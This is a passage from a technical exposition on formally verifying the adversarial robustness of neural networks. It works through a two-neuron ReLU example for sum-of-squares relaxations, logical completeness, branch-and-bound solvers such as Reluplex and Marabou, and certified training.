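To compute with E, we arrange its values in a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to the monomials of degree at most d/2. Each entry is the average of the product of its row's monomial and its column's monomial. The condition E[p²] ≥ 0 means the matrix has no negative eigenvalue.

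### The small network at degree 2

For the two-neuron network the matrix has five rows, for 1, x1, x2, a and b. The largest value that degree 2 allows for a + b is 1 + √2, about 2.414. To write down the proof, let s = a + b and r = a − b, and use the multipliers

> λ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707
>
> μ = (1 + √2)/(2√2) ≈ 0.854
>
> κ = 1/(2(1 + √2)) ≈ 0.207.

Then

> 1 + √2 − s = μ(1 − x1²) + (λ/2)(1 − x2²)
>
> − λ[a² − a(x1 + x2)] − λ[b² − b(x1 − x2)]
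>
> + (λ/2)(r − x2)² + μ(x1 − (√2 − 1)s)² + κ(s − 1 − √2)².

The first line on the right multiplies the input constraints by positive numbers, the second consists of multiples of the ReLU equations, which are zero, and the third contains only squares. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero for every real input. Readers can check the identity by expanding it and comparing coefficients. For example, the constants sum to μ + λ/2 + κ(1 + √2)² = 1 + √2. The x1·s terms cancel because their coefficients are λ from the ReLU equations and −2μ(√2 − 1) = −λ from a square. The proof never uses a ≥ 0 or a ≥ z.

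No degree-2 proof can do better, because a spurious attack reaches 1 + √2. The attack averages two cases with equal weight. Both have x1 = 1, with x2 = 1 in the first and x2 = −1 in the second. The activations are a = (1 + √2 + x2)/2 and b = (1 + √2 − x2)/2.

| Quantity | First case | Second case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| a | 1.707 | 0.707 | 1.207 |
| Correct value of a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
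| b | 0.707 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| Correct value of b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a(a − x1 − x2) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b(b − x1 + x2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| a + b | 2.414 | 2.414 | 2.414 |

Both ReLU equations fail in both cases, but the errors cancel when the cases are averaged. The inequality a ≥ x1 + x2 also fails in the first case but holds on average. A degree-2 search uses only the averages of single variables and of products of two variables, and these averages satisfy every constraint.

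At degree 2, such averages always come from some distribution over points (x1, x2, a, b), because every matrix of this kind is the table of second moments of some distribution. The points in that distribution need not obey the network's equations. At higher degrees, the averages may not come from any distribution.

The small network also shows that a verifier needs good constraints on each neuron even when it tracks relations between neurons. The inequalities a ≤ 1 + x2 and b ≤ 1 − x2, which treat each neuron separately, gave the exact answer of 2. The spurious attack in the table violates them, since the average of a is 1.207 and the average of 1 + x2 is 1. For a single neuron, even the triangle can be tighter than the quadratic conditions. If z ranges from −1 to 4, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.8 at z = 0, while degree 2 allows 1. A verifier can include both kinds of constraint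 in the same semidefinite program.

### Raising the degree

At degree 4, a pseudo-expectation must still satisfy each ReLU equation after multiplication by any polynomial of degree up to 2. Multiplying the left side of the first equation by x2 gives x2 · a(a − x1 − x2), which is −0.5 in both cases in the table. Its average is therefore −0.5 instead of the required zero. The errors no longer cancel, so degree 4 rules out this attack.

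The degree-4 bound for the small network must therefore be below 1 + √2. A degree-2 attack can reach 1 + √2 only if every term in the certificate averages to zero, and only the set of averages in the table achieves this. As the degree rises further, pseudo-expectations "resemble actual expectations more and more" (*Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*, 2017), and the bound falls towards 2. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem by Lasserre that guarantees this convergence, and a later result that the bound usually becomes exact at some finite degree.

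But the matrices grow quickly. With n variables and degree d, a matrix has one row for each monomial of degree at most d/2, which is roughly n to the power d/2 rows for a fixed degree. The small network's four variables give 5 rows at degree 2, 15 at degree 4 and 35 at degree 6. A network with 10,000 activations gives about 10,000 rows at degree 2 and 50 million at degree 4. The running time is n to a power proportional to d. For some problems outside neural networks, researchers have proved that no low degree is enough. Nearly all work on real networks therefore stays at degree 2.

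### What degree 2 verifies

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their program on three classifiers of handwritten digits, using 1,000 test images and pixel changes of up to 0.1. None of the networks had been trained with this relaxation in mind. On a two-layer network trained to keep its gradients small, a gradient attack succeeded on 15% of the images. The semidefinite program failed to certify 20%, and the triangle relaxation failed to certify 97%. On a four-layer network trained on the outputs of an attack, the corresponding figures were 9%, 18% and 100%.

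Part of the second gap arises because both relaxations used interval arithmetic to bound the hidden layers of the deeper network, where a linear verifier would normally use tighter bounds. Loose bounds cannot explain the first gap, since interval arithmetic is exact for the inputs to a single hidden layer.

The semidefinite program's advantage almost disappears on a network that suits linear programming. On a two-layer network trained with Wong and Kolter's linear bound, the semidefinite program left 20% of the images uncertified and the linear program left 22%. A typical image makes only about 20% of that network's hidden neurons unstable, compared with 75% in the network trained on gradients. With fewer unstable neurons, the semidefinite program has less error to correct by relating them to one another.

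The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, while the linear program took about 5. Without quadratic constraints derived from bounds on the hidden layers, the semidefinite program failed on more than 90% of the images. These constraints limit how large the average of a square can be, which leaves less room for errors of opposite sign to cancel.

A factor of five is tolerable, but the factor grows with network size. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) estimate that standard interior-point solvers need time that grows as about n⁶ and memory that grows as about n⁴, where n is the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons thus multiplies the time by about 64 and the memory by about 16. With 10,000 neurons, the solver would need about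 10 petabytes of memory.

Dathathri and colleagues avoid this by searching directly for multipliers:

- Choose a nonnegative multiplier for each constraint, multiply, and add the results to the violation. This gives a quadratic function of all the activations that is at least as large as the violation at every real input.
- Rescale the activations to lie between −1 and 1, and bound the quadratic function using the largest eigenvalue of its matrix.
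- Adjust the multipliers by gradient steps to lower this bound, and repeat.

To estimate the eigenvalue, the algorithm only has to multiply the matrix by a vector. It never stores the matrix, so its memory use grows in proportion to n. Each multiplication takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. As with linear bounds, the search can stop at any time.

An eigenvalue estimate that is slightly too low would make the verifier unsound. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use a fast estimate only during the search, at 0.2 seconds per step on a large convolutional network, and compute a full eigendecomposition for the final bound, which takes 5 minutes. These methods are generally approximate, and *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) points out that a semidefinite solver finds only pseudo-distributions that approximately satisfy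 the constraints.

The table shows some of their results as percentages of 500 test images. Each pixel could change by at most 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Correct | Correct under attack | Verified, triangle | Verified, degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, trained with linear bounds | 92.8 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Digits, fully connected, trained on attacks | 98.4 | 93.4 | 26.6 | 91.0 |
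| Digits, convolutional, trained on attacks | 99.1 | 95.2 | 0.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 74.2 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 80.3 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 32.8 |

The third row is the most impressive result for this approach. The triangle relaxation verified almost none of the inputs, even though an attack rarely succeeded on that network, and degree 2 verified most of the inputs left undecided. For the network in the second row, an earlier interior-point run had verified 82%. Dathathri and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better bounds on the hidden layers. They took those bounds from bound propagation, so the stronger relaxation still relies on a linear one that takes little compute.

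The method has another advantage when the property to verify is quadratic, because a linear method would first have to relax that property. Dathathri and colleagues tested the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a short code into an image, and asked whether small changes to the code could push the image's squared error above a limit. The semidefinite program verified half of the test cases for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

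The last row of the table shows a weaker result. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, which has about 20,000 activations, nearly half of the images that survived the attack remained unverified. Dathathri and colleagues report that this gap widened on bigger networks in preliminary tests. They allowed up to 3 hours on a GPU for each image on the convolutional networks, although most took less. Their linear baseline was the plain triangle, without the stronger inequalities or cutting planes that other verifiers add. The experiment therefore shows that using relations between neurons helps a great deal compared with no strengthening, but not that it is the best use of three hours of computation. More recent methods, such as SDP-CROWN and low-rank solvers, try to capture some of these relations with much less computation.

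### When the relaxation is exact

Representing each quantity as a vector helps explain when degree 2 finds a real attack. In the spurious attack above, the vectors can have one coordinate for each case, so the constant 1 becomes (1, 1) and x2 becomes (1, −1). The average of the product of two quantities is then proportional to the inner product of their vectors. For a real input, all the vectors lie along the same line as the vector for 1, but the relaxation also allows other directions, such as that of x2 here. The ReLU equation requires a to be perpendicular to a − z, so a lies on the sphere whose diameter is the segment from 0 to z.

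In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Richard Zhang (2020) used this picture to study the problem of finding the smallest change to the input that brings the output within ρ of a chosen target. For one neuron, Zhang worked out exactly when the relaxation gives the right answer. If the original input is −1 and the target output is 1, the relaxation is exact except when ρ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. At ρ = 0.75, the nearest successful input is 0.25, a change of 1.25, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of about 1.15.

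For a single hidden layer, Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact under certain conditions on the weights and on ρ. With more layers it is usually loose. This happens even for ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as one ReLU, because the extra layer gives the vectors more freedom to turn away from the line. In tests on 1,000 digit images, the relaxation was exact in every case for the first layer of a convolutional network and in none for two or more layers.

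These results are consistent with the 87.8% that Dathathri and colleagues verified on a deeper network, because a loose bound is enough to verify an image that the network classifies by a wide margin. In the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, the average margin left after an attack was 4.5 for the certified images and 1.2 for the others. The relaxation failed mostly on images that were close to misclassification, and some of those may have real attacks that the gradient search missed.

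A spurious attack can also help to find a real one. In the small network, the inputs of the two cases are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each gives a real output of 2, the true maximum. Zhang found that the solution of the relaxed problem could contain a nearly optimal attack even where the relaxation was loose. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) uses convex relaxations to construct attacks in polynomial time, with provable guarantees, against classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial of degree 1 or 2. It then uses the attacks to train robust classifiers of the same kind. These classifiers are far less expressive than deep networks, but the result shows that the enlarged search can help with attacks and training as well as proofs.

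### Sparse and binary networks

Going beyond degree 2 requires smaller matrices. Each ReLU equation involves only one neuron and the layer before it, so Newton and Papachristodoulou replace one large matrix with a chain of smaller ones, each covering two adjacent layers. For a network with two inputs and eight layers of eight neurons, a degree-4 matrix over all the inputs and activations would have 2,278 rows, while a matrix for two adjacent hidden layers has 153.

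On a random network of this size, they obtained nearly optimal output bounds with degree-2 multipliers, which bring the certificate to degree 4. Multipliers of the lowest degree gave bounds no better than those of an earlier degree-2 method. This is direct evidence that a higher degree removes spurious attacks in multilayer networks. But the network was tiny and untrained, and the running time of the higher-degree version rose steeply as they added layers of this width.

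Yang and colleagues looked for a way to gain accuracy without raising the degree. They studied binary networks, whose neurons output only −1 or 1 according to the sign of their input. A neuron with input z and output y must satisfy y² = 1 and yz ≥ 0. They proved that, for every such network with at least two hidden layers, linear programming bounds some linear function of the neurons more tightly than the plain degree-2 relaxation does. The degree-2 relaxation can be weaker even though it tracks products of variables, because its other constraints are weak.

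Their remedy was to add constraints that are already true for every real input. Suppose that a neuron has n inputs, each −1 or 1, with weights of −1 or 1, and let w be their weighted sum. Then w is at most n, and 1 + y is never negative, so

> (1 + y)(n − w) ≥ 0.

This constraint is redundant in the exact problem, but a degree-2 pseudo-expectation may violate it. Yang and colleagues proved that, with constraints like this one, the degree-2 bound is never worse than the linear bound. The constraints don't enlarge the matrices, and splitting the matrices along the layers loses no accuracy at degree 2.

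They tested the method on two networks for handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, using the first 100 test images. On the first network, when each pixel could change by up to half a grey level, linear programming verified 31 images and the improved degree-2 relaxation verified 60. An exact solver verified 94 and was faster, averaging 1.2 seconds per image against the relaxation's 6.7. With changes of up to 1.5 grey levels, the exact solver slowed to an average of 428 seconds, close to its 600-second limit, but still verified 12 images. The relaxation took 38 seconds and verified 6.

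The order reversed for large changes measured by Euclidean distance. At the middle of the three sizes tested on the first network, the relaxation verified 36 images in an average of 20 seconds, while the exact solver verified 30 in an average of 447 seconds. Yang and colleagues attribute the solver's slowness partly to the linear bounds it uses to discard cases, and suggest replacing them with semidefinite bounds.

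## First-order logic and case splitting: keeping the search exact

In Yang and colleagues' test with changes of up to half a grey level, the semidefinite relaxation failed to prove 40 images robust. The exact solver proved 34 more images robust than the relaxation did, so at least 34 of those failures were false alarms. The relaxation's output gave no way to tell which ones. An exact search that finishes determines whether each image is robust.

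Exact search also works on an existing network, so people don't need to train a less accurate one to suit a relaxation. It takes longer but has no other disadvantage, since a verifier that splits the problem into cases can still use any relaxation within each case. By Mao and colleagues' theorem, a complete verifier built on convex relaxations must eventually split anyway.

A real attack, unlike an undecided result, can also show that the specification is wrong. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which take in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and score five possible manoeuvres. One property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The search found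 violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The cause was a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice, which the researchers judged acceptable.

### Robustness as a sentence about numbers

An attack on the two-neuron network exists exactly when the following is true:

> There exist x1, x2, a and b such that
>
> −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
>
> a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x1 + x2 and (a = 0 or a = x1 + x2)
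>
> b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x1 − x2 and (b = 0 or b = x1 − x2)
>
> a + b ≥ t.

Robustness is the negation of this sentence. Both are sentences of first-order logic, in which "there exists" and "for all" may range over individual numbers but not over sets or sequences of them. A larger network gives a longer sentence of the same kind. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines every verification question this way, as a claim that some input and output satisfy a list of conditions.

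The difficulty lies in the word "or". Without it, the conditions would form a linear program.

### The completeness theorem

A first-order proof starts from axioms and applies fixed rules of inference. A model of the axioms is any collection of objects, with its own addition, multiplication and ordering, in which all the axioms are true. The real numbers are one model of the usual axioms of arithmetic with fractions and order, and the rational numbers are another. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem:

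> A sentence has no proof from the axioms exactly when it is false in some model of the axioms.

Determining whether a proof exists means searching every model of the axioms for a counterexample, including models that nobody had in mind when writing the axioms down. For example, the sentence "some number has a square equal to 2" is true of the real numbers but cannot be proved from the axioms just mentioned, because it is false of the rationals. Adding an axiom that every positive number has a square root excludes the rationals and makes the sentence provable.

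No list of first-order axioms that are true of the real numbers can rule out unintended models that contain infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive fraction. Suppose we add a new symbol e to such a list, together with the conditions e > 0, e < 1, e < 1/2, e < 1/3 and so on. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of these conditions, and some small real number satisfies those. No proof can therefore reach a contradiction, so by the completeness theorem the whole list has a model, in which e is an infinitesimal.

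First-order logic therefore also enlarges the set of attacks to include ones whose inputs are nonstandard numbers, such as (1 − e, 0) in the small network.

### Why nonstandard inputs cause no false alarms

At (1 − e, 0), both neurons output 1 − e, and the total is 2 − 2e. This new input does not violate the bound, since the output is still below 2. The earlier argument that the output never exceeds 2 used only addition and comparison, which work the same way for e.

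The same holds for any ReLU network with rational weights, limits and thresholds. If no real-valued attack fits a given pattern of on and off neurons, Farkas' lemma supplies rational multipliers that combine the pattern's linear constraints into −1 ≥ 0. That is a contradiction in every model, so no nonstandard attack fits the pattern either. There are finitely many patterns, so their multipliers together form a complete proof.

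Alfred Tarski proved a much more general result about real closed fields, which are models of the axioms for ordered arithmetic in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. He showed that all real closed fields satisfy exactly the same first-order sentences. If a sentence is true of the real numbers, it is therefore true in all the nonstandard models as well, and so it has a proof. This result covers specifications that multiply variables together, such as the limit on squared error in Dathathri and colleagues' autoencoder test.

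Tarski's proof also gives a method for deciding every such sentence. It removes the quantifiers one at a time, replacing each quantified statement with an equivalent one about the remaining variables. For example, "there exists x with x² + px + q = 0" becomes p² ≥ 4q. The proof of Farkas' lemma above used the linear version of this method to eliminate unknowns.

First-order logic with case splitting eliminates all spurious attacks, including those that sum-of-squares at a fixed degree leaves behind, but the length of the proof can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

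### Where the guarantee ends

Tarski's theorem applies to one fixed network with a fixed number of inputs. Recurrent networks read a sequence, such as the words of a text, one element at a time. Albarghouthi describes such a network as an infinite family of networks without loops, one for each input length. Robustness on all 20-word inputs can be written as a single formula about real numbers, but robustness on inputs of every length is a claim about all whole numbers, which the language of real closed fields cannot express.

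If a language can express it, Gödel's incompleteness theorem also applies. Any consistent list of axioms that a program can generate, and that covers addition and multiplication of whole numbers, leaves some true sentences without a proof. By the completeness theorem, each of these sentences has a counterexample in some nonstandard model. For a recurrent network, the counterexample would be an input sequence whose length is larger than every ordinary whole number. No attacker could submit such a sequence, but it still prevents a proof. New axioms can remove particular counterexamples but never all of them. Recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program, so some true robustness claims about them must be unprovable in this way.

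Claims about all programs have the same problem. An algorithm can check that a malware detector still flags a given file after each edit in a finite list. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a detector flags every program that would delete a user's files, because no algorithm can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), and the hyperbolic tangent raise a different difficulty because they contain the exponential function, which Tarski's theorem does not cover. Since the 1950s, no one has known whether an algorithm can decide every first-order sentence about real numbers with exponentials. Isac and colleagues proved that verifying networks with a certain set of activation functions, including these two, is equivalent to this open problem. According to *Verisig* (2018), the problem is decidable if Schanuel's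 conjecture is true, which states, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations except the obvious ones.

In practice, this can matter only when the largest violation is exactly zero, because computing more digits of two equal numbers never proves that they are equal. If the largest violation is below zero, a verifier can prove it by cutting the input set into small enough pieces and bounding the violation on each one. If it is above zero, a fine enough search finds an attack. *Verisig* notes that the problem becomes decidable once every constraint is loosened by a small fixed amount.

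### Three cases for the small network

At t = 3, the triangle relaxation could not prove the small network robust. Splitting on the neurons settles the question:

| Case | Upper bound on a + b |
|---|---|
| No split | 3 |
| a off | 2 |
| a on | 3 |
| a on, b on | 2 |
| a on, b off | 2 |

The verifier first splits on a. If a is off, the triangle for b is enough. If a is on, the bound is still 3, because at x1 = x2 = 1 the neuron a really outputs 2 and the triangle allows b to be 1. So the verifier splits this case again, on b. The three cases left at the end cover every input, and each has a linear proof:

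When a is off, 2 − a − b = [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1 − b] + (1 − x1)/2 + (1 + x2)/2. When a and b are both on, 2 − a − b = 2(1 − x1). When a is on and b is off, 2 − a − b = (1 − x1) + (1 − x2).

The first line uses a = 0. The second uses a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, and the third uses a = x1 + x2 and b = 0. Every term on the right is at least zero, so the output is at most 2 in all three cases. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, a two-neuron network whose proof is a tree with three leaves, each closed by linear reasoning.

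Two neurons have four on/off patterns, but three cases were enough because, once a was off, the loose bound on b settled the case without splitting on b. Exact verifiers are practical only when a relaxation can settle a great many patterns at once in this way.

### Branch and bound

The general form of this procedure is branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole problem, and repeats the following steps:

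- Take a case and compute an upper bound on the violation with a relaxation.
- If the bound is below zero, discard the case.
- Otherwise, run the real network on the input that the relaxation suggests. If it is a real attack, stop.
- If not, split the case and put the parts back on the list.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) justifies the procedure with two short lemmas. Discarding a case is safe when its relaxation contains no attacks, because the relaxation includes every real attack in that case. Splitting is safe because any attack in the original case also lies in one of its parts. If the procedure splits on neurons, it must end, because a case in which every neuron is fixed is an ordinary linear program with no spurious attacks.

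A verifier can also split the set of inputs. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 narrows the range of each neuron's input, and the triangle then gives a bound of 8/3 for the right half and 4/3 for the left. Both are below 3, so at t = 3 two cases are enough, whereas splitting on neurons took three. But cutting the inputs never gives a bound of exactly 2, because b can be on or off in any piece around the corner (1, 1), however small, and the triangle then adds a little to the true output. Cutting inputs is also impractical for images, which have thousands of inputs. When Marabou, a widely used verifier, divides a problem among several processors, it cuts the inputs by default only if there are at most ten.

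Mixed-integer programming applies branch and bound to the on-off switches introduced earlier for cutting planes. The solver starts by allowing fractional switches, which in the small network gives the same spurious attack as before, at (1, 0) with both switches at 0.75. It then picks a fractional switch and solves one problem with it set to 0 and another with it set to 1. It keeps the best solution found so far in which every switch is 0 or 1, and discards any case that cannot beat it. When it finishes, it has found the largest violation and answered the yes-or-no question.

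General-purpose solvers of this kind did badly in early tests. In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, each with a satisfying input. It answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. According to its logs, it failed whenever it had to split. DeepPoly and CROWN were not yet available to tighten the input bounds on which the encoding depends. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) include a mode in *Marabou 2.0* that tightens the bounds first and then passes the problem to Gurobi, because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to succeed on different problems.

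### Reluplex and Marabou

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) divide the work between two programs. A SAT solver tries truth values for the basic statements, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. A theory solver checks whether any numbers satisfy the choices made so far. For a neural network, the SAT solver chooses which neurons are on, and the theory solver solves a linear program.

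If the SAT solver tries the on/off patterns one by one, it may have to check all 2^n. On the same eight questions, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each, by moving the ReLU into the theory solver and postponing the choice between on and off.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which looks for a solution to linear constraints by starting with values that break some of the limits and repairing them one at a time. Reluplex stores each neuron's input and output as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose the attacker of the small network needs a + b ≥ 1.5, and write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Every variable starts at 0. One possible run is:

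- The output is too low, so set a to 1.5.
- Now a does not match its input z1, which is still 0. Set z1 to 1.5.
- This requires x1 + x2 = 1.5. Set x1 to its limit of 1 and x2 to 0.5.
- Now z2 is 0.5 but b is still 0. Set b to 0.5.

All the constraints now hold, and the search has found a real attack without having to split into cases. The attack is at (1, 0.5), where the output is 2.

At t = 2.5 there is no attack, and the repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore splits on a neuron after repairing it five times. Between repairs it uses the linear equations to tighten the limits on every variable, which often determines whether other neurons are on or off. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often determined the state of all the rest.

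For one property, proofs finished on 41 ACAS Xu networks and timed out on four others. The completed proofs took an average of about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network. That is slow, but the number of splits is far smaller than the number of activation patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 ReLUs.

Reluplex's search was exact in theory but not in practice, because the program calculated with rounded numbers. Calculating with exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness.

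Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex but now uses a different search by default. Within each case, it adds up how far the neurons' outputs are from their correct values and looks for a point in the relaxed set where this total is zero, which would be a real attack. At the small network's spurious attack (1, 0), both activations are 0.5 too high, so the total is 1. If the search fails, Marabou splits on the neuron with the greatest estimated effect on the total. It also runs bound propagation on every new case, so its exact search relies heavily on the linear methods described above.

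Marabou can check properties other than robustness. Wu and colleagues describe its use on Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a shared computer cluster, to determine whether users could get their jobs run earlier by misstating the resources they need. Marabou proved this impossible for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found real violations for some others.

The sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent have no linear pieces to split on, so Marabou uses a refinement loop. It encloses each curve between straight lines and adds more lines wherever a spurious attack appears.

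### Learning from failed cases

When a search reaches a contradiction, the simplest response is to undo the latest choice. But Beame explains in *CSE 599S Course Notes* that the contradiction may have nothing to do with the most recent choices, so changing them may lead straight back to it. Modern SAT solvers instead identify which choices caused the contradiction and add a conflict clause, which records that those choices cannot all hold together.

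Suppose a and b belong to the first layer of a larger network, and the attacker still needs a + b ≥ 2.5. The verifier has already fixed 20 other neurons when it sets a to off and finds a contradiction. The proof uses only a = 0 and b ≤ 2, so none of the 20 earlier choices matters. The conflict clause is "a is on", and it holds throughout the search. Without it, the verifier might have to rediscover this for every setting of the other 20 neurons, up to about a million times. If a and b are both on, the contradiction depends on both choices, and the clause is "a is off or b is off".

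The multipliers from Farkas' lemma show which choices led to a contradiction. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built *PICID*, a verifier that combines Marabou with a modern SAT solver and derives conflict clauses from the proofs. When a case fails, PICID lists the limits that have nonzero multipliers in the contradiction. It adds the limits that came from choices to the clause, and traces the limits it derived back through their own proofs in the same way. It leaves out limits given in the original problem.

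On four sets of benchmarks, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou at proving that no attack exists, counting only questions that all the compared versions answered. On the ACAS Xu set, PICID settled 137 of 180 questions and Marabou settled 122. The results were mixed when an attack existed. On networks for handwritten digits, PICID found 25 attacks and Marabou found 36. This makes sense, because conflict clauses help a search rule out cases, while finding an attack may depend more on searching the right region early. PICID also chooses which neuron to split on differently from Marabou, so the clauses don't account for all of the speedup.

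These gains are modest compared with those that conflict clauses have brought to SAT solvers. One likely reason is that every neuron in a fully connected network depends on all the neurons in the layer before it, so a contradiction in a deep layer may involve many choices, and a clause with many choices rules out few cases. NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines clause learning with faster incomplete methods, settled all 180 ACAS Xu questions, averaging about 76 seconds per proof.

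A verifier can also reuse conflict clauses from one question when it answers another. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), this is sound when the new question concerns the same network and its allowed inputs and outputs lie within those of the old one. For example, a combination of choices that permits no attack within a distance of 0.1 permits none within 0.05 either. Someone looking for the largest distance at which a network is robust can therefore start large, shrink the distance step by step, and keep every learned clause. If they started small and increased the distance, they would have to discard the clauses at each step.

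## Training networks to withstand the enlarged set of attacks

Exact search still fails to certify many networks that seem robust. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained five image classifiers on the outputs of a gradient attack and gave a leading branch-and-bound verifier 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images on any of the networks, although one network classified 98.97% of handwritten digits correctly under attack. Ten images are a small sample. De Palma verified 17.4% of 500 images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, for one network trained in this way, but almost none for three others.

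One response is to change the network instead of the verifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Even if a network resists every attack, there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier is always easy to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the boundary between classes, but it isn't robust if that distance is tiny. Training can aim for both properties.

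### Minimizing the relaxed worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the score of the right class falls relative to the others. Robust training would ideally minimize the largest loss that any input in S can cause, but computing that loss is as hard as verification, so training methods use a bound on it instead. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which is a lower bound, while certified training uses an upper bound computed from a relaxation. Once this upper bound is low enough, even the spurious attacks fail, and the relaxation proves the network robust.

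To see the difference, let the weight on x2 vary in the small network:

> a = ReLU(x1 + w·x2)
>
> b = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

The original network has w = 1. The largest output is 2 for every w from 0 to 1, and any input with x1 = 1 reaches it. But the intervals give an upper bound of 2 + 2w, and the triangle relaxation gives one of 2 + w.

Suppose again that t = 3. An attack finds an input such as (1, 0), where the output is 2 whatever w is. The gradient with respect to w is therefore zero, so adversarial training leaves w at 1, where neither relaxation can prove the network robust. Training on the interval bound lowers w, and the proof succeeds once w is below 0.5. The largest output is still 2, so the network is easier to verify but no more robust than before.

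The change also makes the network less accurate if the right answer depends on x2. At (0, 1) the original network outputs 1, and the new one outputs less than 0.5. With the triangle relaxation, w has to be only slightly below 1, so training on a tighter relaxation should reduce accuracy less.

### Two early methods

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks with one hidden layer on a semidefinite bound. They started from the fact that a network's output can change by at most ε times the size of its largest gradient within S, where size is the sum of the entries' absolute values. In the small network, with w back at 1, let s1 and s2 be the slopes of the two ReLUs, each between 0 and 1. The gradient is (s1 + s2, s1 − s2), and its size is at most 2. Since the output at (0, 0) is 0 and ε is 1, the output is at most 2, which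 is its true maximum.

On a large network, finding the largest gradient is itself hard, so Raghunathan and colleagues relaxed the problem to a semidefinite program. For the small network, this raises the bound to 1 + √2, the same value the degree-2 sum-of-squares proof gave. The program depends only on the weights, so one solution for each pair of classes covers every image. The researchers trained the bound's multipliers together with the weights, because solving the program again after every change to the weights would be too slow. Finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix takes the most computation in each training step.

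On handwritten digits, their network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered images, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Wong and Kolter's linear bound, which appeared at about the same time, gave a much lower error limit for a different network.

In 2019 Gowal and colleagues got strong results with the crudest relaxation, interval bounds. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, interval training tracks the centre and radius of each neuron's interval. A linear layer multiplies the centres by its weights and the radii by the weights' absolute values, and the ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. This takes little more computation than running the network twice. Training directly on the full intervals was unstable, so Gowal and colleagues raised ε gradually over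 hundreds of passes through the data while shifting the emphasis from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations and measured the share of test images they could certify for pixel changes of up to 0.3. The tightness score summarizes how much each relaxation certifies on one normally trained network as the allowed change grows.

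| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| Intervals at unstable neurons only | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN, with intervals for the hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Wong and Kolter's linear bound | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The loosest relaxation produced the best network. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the best network certifiable with a strictly tighter relaxation is at least as good as the best one certifiable with a looser relaxation. The difficulty must therefore be in finding good weights, and they identified two properties that make this search harder.

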